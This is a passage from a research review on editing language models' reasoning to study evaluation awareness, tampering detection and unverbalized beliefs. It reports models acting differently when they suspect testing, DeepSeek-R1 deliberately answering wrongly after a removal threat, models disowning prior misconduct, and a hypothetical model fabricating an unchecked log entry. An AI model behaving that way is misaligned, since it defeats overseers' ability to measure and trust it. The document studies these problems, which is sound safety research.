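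The experiment doesn't show whether suspecting a test raises refusals at all. The refusal rate after each of the twelve sentences was higher than the 42% in the runs that Zhuang and Aranguri started from, but that 42% comes from a single run per prompt. They didn't continue those runs from the same point without an edit, or with a neutral sentence that also began with "Wait".

It is also unclear whether these sentences are about evaluation. Someone "testing my boundaries" could be a safety researcher or a criminal looking for a way past the model's defences. The safety score would be misleading if the model refuses because it thinks a researcher is watching, but not if it refuses because it has concluded that the user is acting in bad faith, since it should then refuse real criminals for the same reason.

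A researcher could separate suspicion of the user from the belief that the request is a test by inserting each on its own. For suspicion, she could insert "The user might be trying to trick me into helping with an attack", and for the test, "This request comes from a published benchmark, so nobody will use the answer". The second sentence might even make the model more willing to answer, because it implies that answering would do no harm. None of the four studies appears to have made this comparison.

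### Why the studies disagree

The position of the inserted sentence is the explanation with the most direct evidence. Knecht and colleagues varied the position while keeping the models and prompts the same, and on political statements nearly the whole effect disappeared when they inserted the sentence later. Fan and colleagues inserted theirs at the start, so position probably explains part of the difference. It doesn't explain all of it, because Zhuang and Aranguri cut the chain of thought at random positions and still found that the wording mattered.

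Knecht and colleagues were also less likely to find an effect on safety because they sent their requests without a jailbreak, and the models rarely did anything harmful. Suppose that mentioning a test cuts the odds of a harmful response to a third. A model that gives harmful responses 50% of the time would then drop to 25%, with an $\omega$ of 0.5. A model that gives them 2% of the time would drop to 0.7%, with an $\omega$ of only 0.09, even though the odds fell by the same factor.

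Knecht and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but nobody seems to have tested it by adding jailbreaks to the same requests. The limit wouldn't explain the moral and political results, where the models weren't already giving the safest possible answer. Room to improve also doesn't guarantee a large effect. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.3 70B rose only from 5% to 16% safe responses.

Averaging across models can also hide real changes. On the political statements, gpt-oss-120b moved 26.1 points towards left-leaning answers when its reasoning mentioned a test, while the other models that moved became noncommittal. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* gives an even clearer example, though it concerns the prompt instead of the reasoning. When the system prompt mentioned that safety researchers were about to review the response, Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 points less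 likely to refuse harmful requests and Qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely. The average is a fall of 6 points, much smaller than either model's change. On the safety benchmark used by Knecht and colleagues, however, averaging cancelled out little, because Qwen3-32B produced most of the effect and every other model had an $\omega$ below 0.08.

Qwen3-32B is also the main model that Zhuang and Aranguri studied, so the choice of model probably explains some of the disagreement. But it can't explain the conflicting results for Kimi K2.5. Aranguri and Bloom found that mentioning a test affected that model's refusals on FORTRESS, while Knecht and colleagues found almost no effect on their own safety benchmark.

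The two studies of Kimi K2.5 differed in their requests, edits and scoring. Aranguri and Bloom started from sentences the model had written itself and measured whether it complied. Knecht and colleagues mostly inserted their own sentences and rated harmfulness from 0 to 4. Any of these differences could be responsible, and nobody has yet varied them one at a time.

The kind of test could matter here too. If a sentence only mentions an evaluation, the model has to infer what the evaluator wants. One model might infer that it should refuse, and another that it should show how well it follows instructions. Zhuang and Aranguri showed that specifying the kind of test changes refusal rates on FORTRESS, but they didn't try this on the benchmarks where Knecht and colleagues found no effect.

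A good next step would be to give Kimi K2.5 both sets of requests, using the same edits and the same measure of refusal. If the effect appeared only on FORTRESS, the researcher could add a jailbreak to the other requests. If mentioning a test then changed how often the model refused those requests too, it had probably been refusing them too often before the jailbreak for an effect to show. If it still made no difference, the effect would more likely depend on something about the content of the FORTRESS requests.

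## Does the model notice that its reasoning was changed?

Besides suspecting a test, a model can suspect that somebody has changed its reasoning, and act on that suspicion instead of the inserted belief. In the warehouse case, a model that reads "Nobody will check this against the log" might decide it would never have written this, infer that somebody is experimenting on it, and leave the 14th blank. The researcher would see no effect and might conclude that the model is honest without oversight, even though it thought somebody was watching.

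Suppose a fraction $d$ of continuations suspect the edit. If $r_b$ is the rate of made-up entries when the model accepts the belief and $r_s$ is the rate when it suspects tampering, the researcher measures

$$r_{\text{measured}}=(1-d)\,r_b+d\,r_s$$

With invented rates of 40% and 2%, and suspicion in 30% of runs, she would measure 28.6% instead of 40%.

A model that doesn't simply accept an edit can show it in four ways:

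- It reports the edit when somebody asks whether its reasoning was changed.
- It remarks on the edit unprompted, for example by writing "I didn't write that line about nobody checking."
- It corrects the text as an ordinary mistake: "Wait, Dana is going through this on Friday."
- It silently ignores the text and leaves the field blank.

The first can occur with any of the others, because the question comes after the model has responded. It can occur even when the model did what the edit implied.

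Most studies measure only some of these. Napa and colleagues mainly asked models whether their reasoning had been modified. A group of researchers who published informal results in November 2025 mainly did the same, but also ran one experiment on what a model writes while still reasoning. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models too, and separately measured unprompted remarks and what they call resistance, which covers both correcting the text and silently ignoring it. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, measured unprompted remarks and corrections in models' answers, not their reasoning. Kang and colleagues measured corrections by labelling continuations by hand, and *Thought Branches* recorded how often a model carried on as if an inserted sentence weren't there.

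### What models report when asked

The informal study used DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The researchers altered the first half of a chain of thought about a maths problem, then let the model finish its reasoning and answer. They told the model in the prompt that they would modify its thoughts in half of the trials and leave the rest unchanged as controls, and asked it to say which kind of trial this was.

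With that design, a model that always answers "no" is right half the time. Accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12\big(\text{share of edits caught}+1-\text{share of false alarms}\big)$$

so a model that catches 40% of edits and raises no false alarms scores 70%, not 40%.

The researchers removed or inserted random tokens, removed random sentences, or had another model paraphrase the latest sentence. Models reported changes more often when there were more of them, but failed to report even large alterations in over half of the runs. When the researchers replaced a sentence with "I'm a pirate!", DeepSeek-R1 reported a modification 42.2% of the time and gpt-oss-120b only 1.4%. DeepSeek-R1 identified the replaced sentence more often, in 56.8% of cases, because it had to name the most likely candidate even when it thought nothing had changed. Both models identified paraphrased sentences about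 as often as random guessing would. The researchers found it hard to make gpt-oss-120b understand that a user could change its reasoning, so its low scores may partly reflect confusion about the question.

Napa and colleagues ran a more systematic version with gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. They used difficult science questions, a broader set of exam questions, and competition maths, and again modified half of the chains of thought. The models' accuracy at detecting the changes was usually a little above 50%, and often indistinguishable from chance. On the science and exam questions, most results were no better than chance even when the researchers had deleted the last half of the reasoning. Replacing the whole chain with one from another model was about as hard to detect. Models did no better judging the text while still reasoning than judging it afterwards.

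An irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest was easier to spot. But when the researchers inserted a sentence that concerned the problem but didn't follow from the previous step, accuracy fell well below 50%. Always answering "no" would score 50%, so perhaps some replies lacked a verdict in the required format and counted as wrong. A belief edit is much more like the relevant sentence than the one about the rainforest.

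Models were even worse at finding the change. Napa and colleagues told them that somebody had altered one step and whether the change was an insertion, a deletion or a paraphrase. On the exam questions, every model located only a few percent of deletions and paraphrases. Models located the rainforest sentence more often, with success rates ranging from 42.5% for gpt-oss-120b to 89.5% for Qwen3-235B.

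To test whether models have special knowledge of their own reasoning, Napa and colleagues repeated the test with chains of thought from other models and found no significant difference on the exam questions. They conclude that models spot abnormal reasoning in general and don't rely on knowing their own style. The comparison gives this conclusion limited support, because about 200 questions per condition could easily miss a difference of less than ten points, and a model can notice that half the reasoning is missing without knowing its own style. The replacement test is better evidence, because the model only had to tell another model's reasoning from its own, and it mostly couldn't. In two of the successes described in the paper, Qwen3-235B noticed that the replacement matched its conclusions to the wrong answer options. So it caught the edit by comparing the text with the prompt, and the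 warehouse model could catch a sentence that contradicts Dana's email in the same way.

### Going back without reporting anything

Wang and colleagues use the term prefill awareness for a model's ability to distinguish its own earlier output from text that someone else inserted or changed. They tested this with harmless questions, because a model that abandons an inserted plan to commit fraud may be refusing the fraud rather than noticing the insertion. They wrote 1,527 questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and for each model kept only those it answered the same way in all seven wordings. Then they inserted text that argued for the other option, either in the reasoning, at the start of the answer or as a complete earlier turn. After the model responded, they asked it whether all of the text was its own.

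Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 34% of the edits to its reasoning, 35% of the edits to its answer and 9% of the invented earlier turns. It never flagged text that it had written itself. These rates correspond to accuracies of roughly 55 to 68%.

Opus's behaviour often didn't match what it said about whether its reasoning had been edited. With edited reasoning, it went back to its usual preference in 48.6% of runs. In about half of those, or 25% of all runs, it then said that the text was its own. In another 11% of runs, it followed the edited text but flagged it. A researcher who only asked Opus about tampering would therefore miss about half of the runs in which her edit failed, and would doubt some in which it worked. Across eight models, accuracy at detecting edits had almost no correlation with resistance to them (0.08).

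The difference was larger on questions about power-seeking, deception and everyday morality, where Opus returned to its usual position in 86.8% of runs with edited reasoning, while its detection accuracy fell to 52.7%. When it objected openly, it blamed the question or called the inserted text its own error. In one case, the inserted reasoning began to argue that queueing for hours at a licensing office is more pleasant than not queueing. The model wrote "No wait, that's overthinking this" and gave the sensible answer. So the model can reject a claim and act on its usual view without noticing that someone else wrote the claim.

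The style and content of the inserted text also had separate effects. When another model had rephrased the text, the odds that Opus flagged it rose almost fivefold, but Opus was no more likely to go back to its own preference. When the text argued against Opus's preference instead of for it, the odds that Opus went back to that preference were 32 times higher, and the odds that it flagged the text were less than twice as high.

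Wang and colleagues tried to make edits harder to detect by imitating the model's style. They had the tested model itself write the inserted text, with five of its ordinary replies to copy. The share of edited reasoning that was flagged dropped from 34% to 6% for Opus 4.5 and from 89% to 4% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. Resistance also fell, but by much less. A tampering check would therefore make a well-disguised edit look safer than it is, because most of the remaining resistance wouldn't show up in the check.

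Wang and colleagues couldn't edit Claude's real reasoning, so they put the text in its visible reply, after a tag that marks it as thinking. When Opus explained why it had flagged such text, it cited an unusual structure 97% of the time, mainly the tag. The tag probably isn't the full explanation, because Opus's unedited replies in the paper's examples also contain it. But it may have made Opus more suspicious than it would be inside its normal reasoning, which would have raised the detection rates.

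An experiment from the informal study had a similar result in a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The system prompt instructed the model to be an evil medical assistant and to call out any tampering. Halfway through its reasoning, the researchers inserted a reminder to give accurate and ethical advice. The model called out tampering in 38% of cases, with 2% false alarms, but harmful answers fell only from 100% to 92%. If both figures describe the same runs, at least 54% of runs ended in harmful advice without any mention of tampering. This is an extreme case of an edit that contradicts the prompt, because the system prompt had ordered the harmful behaviour.

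### Remarks that nobody asked for

Models almost never mention an edit unprompted. Napa and colleagues ran early tests without warning the models, which didn't comment even when half of their reasoning was missing or all of it came from another model.

Wang and colleagues gave 14 models ordinary conversations in which they had replaced one of the assistant's earlier replies, and asked only for more help. For every model, fewer than 1% of the continuations mentioned tampering. In one conversation, about a user's anger at a Holocaust denier, the replacement was a passage about a programming tool called LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100% when asked about it, but when asked only to continue, it responded to the user's anger and ignored the LangChain passage.

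Cetoli tested a more disruptive edit. While 19 open-weight models answered simple factual questions, a program replaced every "the" they wrote with an unrelated word, such as "canoe" or "doormat". Depending on the model, they remarked that a word was out of place in 1% to 46% of replies and still gave the right answer in 12% to 48%. They stated that a word had been substituted in fewer than one reply in a thousand. Models usually gave an innocent explanation instead. One apologised for a slip, and another suggested that the user had made a typing error when asking how many letters the English alphabet has.

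Cetoli also measured surprisal, which is $-\ln p$ for a token to which the model gave probability $p$. For all 19 models, the average surprisal of the next eight tokens was higher after a swap than in an untouched answer, by 0.06 to 0.54. This means the model typically gave the tokens it wrote about 6% to 42% less probability. The model with the largest rise, gpt-oss-20b, remarked on the odd word in only 13% of its replies. Most of the replies became incoherent or fixated on the odd word. An edit can therefore disturb what a model writes next even if the model never comments on it. The rise in surprisal isn't evidence that the model detected the tampering without saying so, since a strange word makes the next few words harder to predict wherever it came from.

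### How the question creates suspicion

A researcher can't rely on the model to mention unprompted that its reasoning was changed, but asking or warning the model also influences it. A warning suggests a possibility the model might never have considered, and the model can then treat any awkward sentence as evidence of editing.

Wang and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 in the system prompt that somebody might have inserted text. With this warning, the model resisted the inserted text 17 to 45 percentage points more often, depending on where the text was, and flagged it 24 to 28 points more often. With invented earlier turns, the share of untouched runs that counted as resistance also rose, from 1% to 12%. The warning therefore changes the behaviour that the researcher is trying to measure.

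Opus also detected fewer edits of every kind when the later question didn't mention prefills or tampering. When it could reason before answering, it flagged 95% of the edits to its reasoning, compared with 34% when it had to answer at once. The model can evidently detect an edit when someone suggests the possibility and gives it time to think, but it may not have noticed the edit when it acted.

The rate of false alarms varies a lot with the situation. In the informal study, DeepSeek-R1 almost never reported tampering in untouched reasoning about marketing questions. After the researchers told it they would remove it if it performed too well, it began to answer wrongly on purpose and reported tampering in 20% of untouched runs. It had often become confused about which wrong answer to choose, and blamed its confusion on an edit. In a test by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 denied that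 most of its successful coding sessions were its own. Cetoli cites earlier research in which models were biased towards saying "yes" to such questions.

Some cues come from the researcher's own software. A testing tool used by Wang and colleagues marked some messages with tags that models could see but people using the normal viewer couldn't. When the tags were left in, Opus 4.5's answers about who had written a set of chat transcripts changed by 24 points. Researchers should therefore read the exact text the model receives.

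In the warehouse experiment, she should give no warning, let every continuation finish, and record whether the model made up the entry. She should ask about tampering only after that, and she should ask in the control and unedited arms as well as the edited one. She shouldn't discard the runs in which the model says yes, because those may differ from the others in ways that also affect its honesty. She could insert "Someone may have changed my reasoning" in a separate arm to find out how much suspicion could matter. If the model makes up entries as often there as in the unedited arm, suspicion alone probably has little effect on this decision, though the model could still reject the claim for other reasons.

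### Do stronger models detect more?

Newer Claude models seem to be better at it. In the test with replaced replies, Wang and colleagues also asked each model to rate how likely it was that a given reply had been inserted or edited. They scored the ratings by the chance that a replaced reply gets a higher rating than an original one, which is 0.5 for guessing:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.80 |
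| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 |

GPT-5.2 also did better than GPT-4o, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the older and smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash. Within one generation, Sonnet 4.5 flagged far more edits to its reasoning than the larger Opus 4.5. Cetoli found no clear relationship between a model's size and how often it noticed the swapped words, and none of the four models Napa and colleagues tested was consistently best. General capability may help, but which company trained the model appears to matter at least as much.

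The trend among Claude models is a reason for caution about safety tests that present text a model didn't write as its own. Wang and colleagues gave models 500 synthetic transcripts in which the assistant had already begun to do something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research. Recent models usually declined to continue. GPT-5.2 declined about 94% of the time, compared with about 58% for the older Claude 3 Haiku. But when asked, Claude Opus 4.5 said in 88% of cases that it hadn't written the earlier messages. The test had no genuine transcripts for comparison, so some of those denials could be unwillingness to admit bad behaviour. If the rest are real recognition, part of the apparent improvement may come from models treating the misconduct as someone else's, and they might behave worse after starting it themselves.

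## What if the belief behind the behaviour is never written down?

Suppose the warehouse model leaves the 14th blank because it has read Dana's email, but writes in its reasoning only that a missing record should be reported as missing. A researcher who wants to know how it would act without oversight has no sentence about Dana to replace. The researcher can still insert "Nobody will check this against the log", but the email remains in the prompt and the model may keep acting on it.

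Recent models seem to recognise more than they write. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for the older Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. The question may have prompted some of this recognition, so the figures don't prove that Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated while it was acting. But they do show that a model that mentions evaluations less often isn't always worse at recognising them.

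### Two models with the same null result

An edit to the reasoning leaves the direct path from the prompt to the action as it was. Here are invented rates at which two models make up the fire-door entry:

| Email in the prompt | Sentence in the reasoning | Model that ignores oversight | Model that relies on the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana will check | Dana will check | 2% | 2% |
| Dana will check | Nobody will check | 2% | 2% |
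| Nobody will check | Dana will check | 2% | 40% |
| Nobody will check | Nobody will check | 2% | 40% |

An editing experiment compares only the first two rows, in which the models behave identically. The researcher can't tell from this null result whether the belief doesn't affect the model or affects it independently of the text.

Let $F(e,s)$ be the rate with email $e$ and sentence $s$. The edit measures $F(e,s')-F(e,s)$. She also needs to measure $F(e',s)-F(e,s)$ by changing the email and keeping the reasoning the same. If that difference isn't zero, the model uses the email in some way that doesn't go through the copied text. The email's effect could still go through text the model writes after the cut, so to isolate the direct path she would have to copy the whole chain of thought and sample only the action.

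If neither change has an effect, she should give the model the new email and let it reason from the beginning. Only a rate that stays at 2% in this test would be decent evidence that the belief is inactive, and even then the model might have failed to draw the right conclusion from the email.

### A model that marks when it thinks it is being tested

To test how well a method detects unwritten beliefs, researchers need to know when a model holds the belief. Hua and colleagues built a model for this by finetuning Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B, a reasoning model, to add type hints to its Python code when it thinks it is being evaluated. Type hints are optional notes on what kind of value a function takes and returns, as in `def total(prices: list[float]) -> float` instead of `def total(prices)`. A short follow-up study by UK AISI mainly used the simplest version of the model, which was trained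 on documents stating that evaluators prefer professional formatting, including type hints, while ordinary users prefer minimal code.

A program can check code for type hints, so this behaviour can be measured without a judge. The original model used them in 11 or 12% of its answers whether or not the prompt mentioned an evaluation, so any larger difference must come from the finetuning. Type hints are also harmless, which makes the result easier to interpret. A refusal could come from ordinary safety training as easily as from suspicion of a test, but a model has little reason to add type hints in only one of the two settings unless it is responding to the evaluation.

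The excess of type hints in evaluations therefore measures how strongly the model responds to being evaluated, and the researcher can separately record whether the model wrote anything about being evaluated. This assumes that the model is responding to the evaluation itself. If it has only learned to add type hints after certain words, the excess would look the same, but it would be hard to call that a belief.

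### What remains when the mentions are gone

UK AISI gave the model coding questions with prompts that explicitly described either an evaluation or real use. When the model could reason, it used type hints in about 70% of evaluation runs and 12% of real-use runs. Almost all of the additional use came in runs where the model also wrote that it was being evaluated, which suggests that reading the reasoning can help identify a model's beliefs.

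When told to answer without reasoning, the model still used type hints in about 25% of evaluation runs, compared with 11% in real use, although it almost never mentioned the evaluation. So information about the evaluation could affect the code without any written reasoning. Kroiz, Kocher and Hua also conclude in *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?* that models can be aware of an evaluation without saying so.

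The study then took runs that mentioned the evaluation and resampled them, either from the start or from just before the paragraph with the first mention, until the model produced a version that never mentioned it. If the mention had been necessary for the excess, the rate of type hints should have fallen to roughly 10%, but the model still used them about half the time.

The follow-up study distinguishes three routes from the evaluation to the type hints:

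1. **Explicit:** the model writes that it is being evaluated and then adds type hints.
2. **Implicit:** recognising an evaluation leads the model to write about something else, such as professional coding standards, and this leads to type hints.
3. **Latent:** the evaluation affects the code without going through the reasoning.

It also gives rough estimates of how many evaluation runs have type hints because of each route:

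| Condition | Explicit | Implicit | Latent | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning allowed | 60% | – | – | 10% |
| Mentions resampled away | – | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| No reasoning | – | – | 15% | 10% |

The even split in the middle row assumes that the latent route contributes as much when the model reasons as when it doesn't, which nobody has checked. The 60% in the first row counts runs in which the mention and the excess type hints occurred together. Since half of the excess remains without the mention, many of those runs would probably have had type hints anyway. The other routes may have been active all along, or they may take over when the model can't use the explicit one.

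An editor can reach the explicit route easily, the implicit one with difficulty and the latent one not at all. But removing a mention is also a weaker test than contradicting it. In the steering researchers' one example, a flat contradiction did get rid of the type hints. A plausible reason is that a contradiction gives the model a recent statement to act on, while a removal leaves nothing in the reasoning to oppose the evidence in the prompt.

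### How large is the residual effect?

Montoya, Haskins and Adams took the same approach in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They resampled the reasoning of models trained to use type hints more often in evaluations, until their monitor no longer detected any mention of an evaluation. In the main model, a version of Nemotron, type hints remained 7.0 percentage points more common in evaluation than in deployment. In a smaller Qwen3.5 model with similar training, the remaining gap was 65.3 points.

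For comparison, UK AISI estimates that resampling would leave type hints in about 40% of all evaluation runs, about 28 points above the rate in real use. UK AISI deliberately chose the prompts that produced the biggest difference between the two settings, and reports that small changes of wording made the effect much weaker. So the difference between 7 and 28 points may be due more to prompts and training than to how Nemotron reasons. The remaining gap also has to be compared with the gap before resampling, because 7 points would be most of a 10-point gap but a small part of a 60-point gap.

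The 65.3 points are more worrying for the editing method, because a researcher could remove every visible sign of the belief in that model and leave a large behavioural difference almost unchanged. Training may have linked the cue to the type hints so strongly that the smaller model didn't need to reason about it. The behaviour would then be closer to a reflex. On the dispositional definition, a reflex in one kind of task isn't enough for belief, because the model would also have to rely on the same information in other decisions.

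Montoya and colleagues found some evidence that the model represents more than a coding habit. They trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) to distinguish evaluation from deployment in prompts unrelated to code. On coding answers whose reasoning no longer mentioned an evaluation, the probes still scored 0.81 for Nemotron and 0.71 for Qwen3.5, compared with 0.5 for guessing. However, a probe can detect information that the model has read but isn't using.

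In a harder test, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation or the symbol in its reasoning. This model had to infer which prompts were tests. It produced the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but on only 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The symbol therefore tracks whether a prompt looks like an exam much better than whether it looks like a safety test.

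They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations before it appeared. The best probe had a median score of 0.66 across four sets of prompts. Two more elaborate methods did about as well. One translates activations into likely words (0.72), and the other trains a copy of the model to answer questions about the activations (0.63). On one set of prompts, the opening word alone, "Answer" or "Make", predicted the symbol with a score of 0.97, so a method could score well there without detecting a belief.

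Changing the prompt worked far better. When the system prompt stated that the situation wasn't an evaluation, the rate on exam questions fell from 99.7% to 0.1%. Describing the situation as deployment only lowered it to 98.3%, perhaps because a deployed model can still be given a test. Rewriting the prompt can evidently change an unwritten belief, provided the new prompt denies exactly what the model believes. It would be useful to insert the same denial into this model's reasoning and compare the effects. Researchers can also change the activations directly. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that this can produce more test-like behaviour without a proportional rise in mentions.

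### Documents about tests

Researchers trained all these models to display a signal, which may make the link between belief and behaviour unusually direct. In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026) trained models only on information about what evaluations look like. They used about 106 million tokens of synthetic documents covering seven features of evaluations, including ethical dilemmas, placeholder text and answers that are easy to verify. After this training, Nemotron refused 30.7% of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, up from 9.7%. In scenarios where a model has a reason to act against its company, Nemotron's rate of harmful actions fell from 39.7% to 2.8%.

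They then kept only the responses in which the model never mentioned being evaluated. The trained Nemotron was still safer than the original on five of six benchmarks, with refusals up by 8.9 points on average. Qwen3 was safer on four, with refusals up by 9.1 points. These gains can't come from removing mentions of the test, because the responses contained none.

It is less clear that an unwritten belief about being tested caused them. Training on documents about harmful requests and ethical dilemmas could make a model more cautious in general. This fits with Nemotron also refusing 12.2% of the harmless requests in a set designed to catch excessive caution, compared with 4.5% without the training. The third model, GLM 4.7 Flash, refused fewer harmful requests on two benchmarks after the training, including AgentHarm, where its refusal rate fell from 50.0% to 43.4%. It took fewer harmful actions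 in the company scenarios, but training on random web pages reduced them just as much.

The comparison with random web pages is more favourable for Qwen3. Its refusals on AgentHarm fell from 8.0% to 5.1% after training on those pages but rose to 22.7% after training on the documents about tests. To check whether the model refuses more because it recognises tests, researchers could rewrite the same requests without the seven features. Recognition would be the likely cause if the extra refusals disappeared, but if they remained, the model would simply have become more cautious.

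### Influence spread over many sentences

A belief can also affect behaviour through the text even if no sentence states it. The clearest case is the professor's hint in *Thought Branches*, which still swayed the answer through copied reasoning that never mentioned the hint.

The paper calls the hint's effect "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases a long series of choices about what to recall, how to present it and when to reconsider. For instance, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. Neither backtracking nor sudden jumps were typical, though a model without the hint could have noticed and backtracked if the hint had produced blatantly bad arguments, and copying a single step would have produced a sudden jump if the hint had acted only there.

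Some invented numbers show why this defeats a one-sentence edit. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer 20% of the time without the hint, and that each of 20 nudged sentences adds 0.1 to the log-odds of giving it. Then

$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\operatorname{logit}(0.20)+20\times0.1,\qquad p\approx65\%$$

If the researcher neutralises one of the twenty sentences, $p$ falls only to about 63%. With 200 continuations per arm, the standard error of the difference is nearly 5 points, so she would almost certainly miss the drop. She would conclude that the sentence didn't matter, and would conclude the same about each of the other nineteen, although together they account for 45 points.

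The missing "Waits" are even harder to deal with. The hint works partly by making the model leave them out, so a researcher has no sentence to remove. She could insert "Wait" at many positions, but that would also make the model reconsider for reasons unrelated to the hint.

Decisions about people can work the same way. *Thought Branches* also had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a job applicant, using the same CV under names typical of Black or white men and women. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in this kind of reasoning. The researchers grouped similar sentences from hundreds of chains of thought, then measured how each group changed the chance of an interview and how often it appeared with each name. For example, sentences describing the applicant as overqualified strongly pushed the model towards rejection. If the model writes such sentences more often for one name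 than for another, the name affects the decision through ordinary-looking remarks.

Replacing "this applicant is overqualified" in one chain of thought would test the effect of that remark, not of the name. To measure the name's total effect, the researcher has to change the name in the prompt and let the model reason again from the start.

### Decisions made before the reasoning

The model might also have settled on its answer before it writes anything. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested for this in five small chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. They gave the models four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sport is plausible.

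They recorded the activations $x$ at the last token before the reasoning. From 500 training questions of each kind, they computed the average activations before a "yes" answer and before a "no", and took the difference:

$$w=\mu_{\text{yes}}-\mu_{\text{no}}$$

For a new question, they predicted the answer from the cosine similarity between $x$ and $w$. They also took 50 questions that each model had answered correctly and replaced the reasoning, once with an ellipsis and once with a minimally altered version that implied the opposite answer. These are the ranges across the five models:

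| Question | Score of the prediction | Answer changed with no reasoning | Answer changed with misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logic | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social rules | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |

Cox and colleagues conclude that the models often decide first and reason afterwards. Pushing the activations along $w$ changed the answer in more than half of cases, which shows that the activations also had a causal effect. Sometimes the models then invented facts to support the new answer. One model was told that Mel finished above Ada in a golf tournament, but after the push it reasoned that Ada had finished above Mel and so came first.

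In the tests with misleading reasoning, the researchers could predict the answer on anachronisms almost perfectly in advance, and the models hardly needed their reasoning, yet editing it usually changed the answer. Edits worked less often on logic, where the answer was hardest to predict. A model can therefore start out strongly inclined towards one answer and still follow text that contradicts it. How predictable an answer is beforehand is a poor guide to whether an edit will work.

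A successful prediction also doesn't prove that the model has already decided. The activations may represent something about the question that the model will later use in its reasoning, such as that a phone doesn't belong in 1945. Cox and colleagues think the probes detect general concepts like "impossible" rather than a finished answer.

The evidence for reasoning models is much weaker. In gpt-oss-20b, the answer was much harder to predict on every task except anachronisms, and pushing the activations had almost no effect on any of the four tasks. This is consistent with the idea that reasoning models do more of their reasoning in the text. But this was only one model, and a decision such as whether to tell a user about a broken test may take less reasoning than a logic problem.

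### Reading the probability of an unwritten sentence

A researcher who can see a model's token probabilities can look for an unstated belief without access to activations. Aranguri stops the reasoning at the end of each sentence, appends "The user might be testing", and calculates how likely the model was to write it by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The model never has to generate the sentence. If the probability is one in a thousand, ordinary sampling would need about a thousand continuations from that point to produce the sentence once, whereas the calculation takes a single pass through the model.

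With Kimi K2.5, the editing test distinguished harmful requests in the FORTRESS benchmark from real conversations with a score of 0.79, using one chain of thought per prompt. Counting how often the model mentioned a test scored only 0.75, even with a hundred chains per prompt. The editing test scored 0.74 even before the model had written any reasoning, and appending "This is clearly a test" then raised the score to 0.83.

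Whether a particular chain of thought mentioned a test explained only 0.4% of the variation in its highest probability of doing so, while whether the prompt ever produced such a mention in a hundred attempts explained 24.9%. So a run that doesn't mention a test is about as likely to have done so as one that does, and which runs mention one may be largely down to chance. Comparing the two kinds of run therefore doesn't show how a model that suspects a test differs from one that doesn't. It might still show the effect of writing the suspicion down, which Aranguri suggests could be what changes behaviour.

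The test could also show whether an edit has lasted. The warehouse researcher could insert "Nobody will check this", let the model write ten more sentences, and then measure the probability of "Dana will check this". If that probability is as high as in the control arm, the edit hasn't lasted, whatever the model does about the 14th. The control is necessary because a sentence's probability also depends on its length, wording and subject.

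The method has several limitations. It tracks one exact wording, "The user might be testing", which began only 13.3% of the sentences in which Kimi mentioned some kind of test. It doesn't reveal what the model thinks the test is for, or whether it suspects a researcher or just a troublesome user. It also works badly for beliefs that models rarely express. Aranguri tried to compare sentences about evaluation with sentences about deployment, so far without success, because models seldom say that they are deployed. "Nobody will check this" may pose the same problem, since people rarely write down that nothing unusual is happening.

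The most serious gap is that a model may act on a belief it has learned not to state. Training that makes a model less likely to write "The user might be testing" would lower the measured probability even if the model recognised tests as well as before. Donnelly and colleagues' model would be good for checking this, because the § in its answers shows when it has recognised an exam question. If the probability stayed low on questions where the model then produced the symbol, a low probability in other models couldn't rule out an unwritten belief.

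## What can be edited when a model reasons in vectors instead of words?

Even if a model never writes down its belief about Dana, it usually writes down the rest of its reasoning. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 refused to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. Its written reasoning gave ethical grounds and didn't mention a test. But when Anthropic used a tool that translates the model's activations into English, the output included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A researcher wouldn't have found that suspicion in the written reasoning, but she could still have edited the ethical argument.

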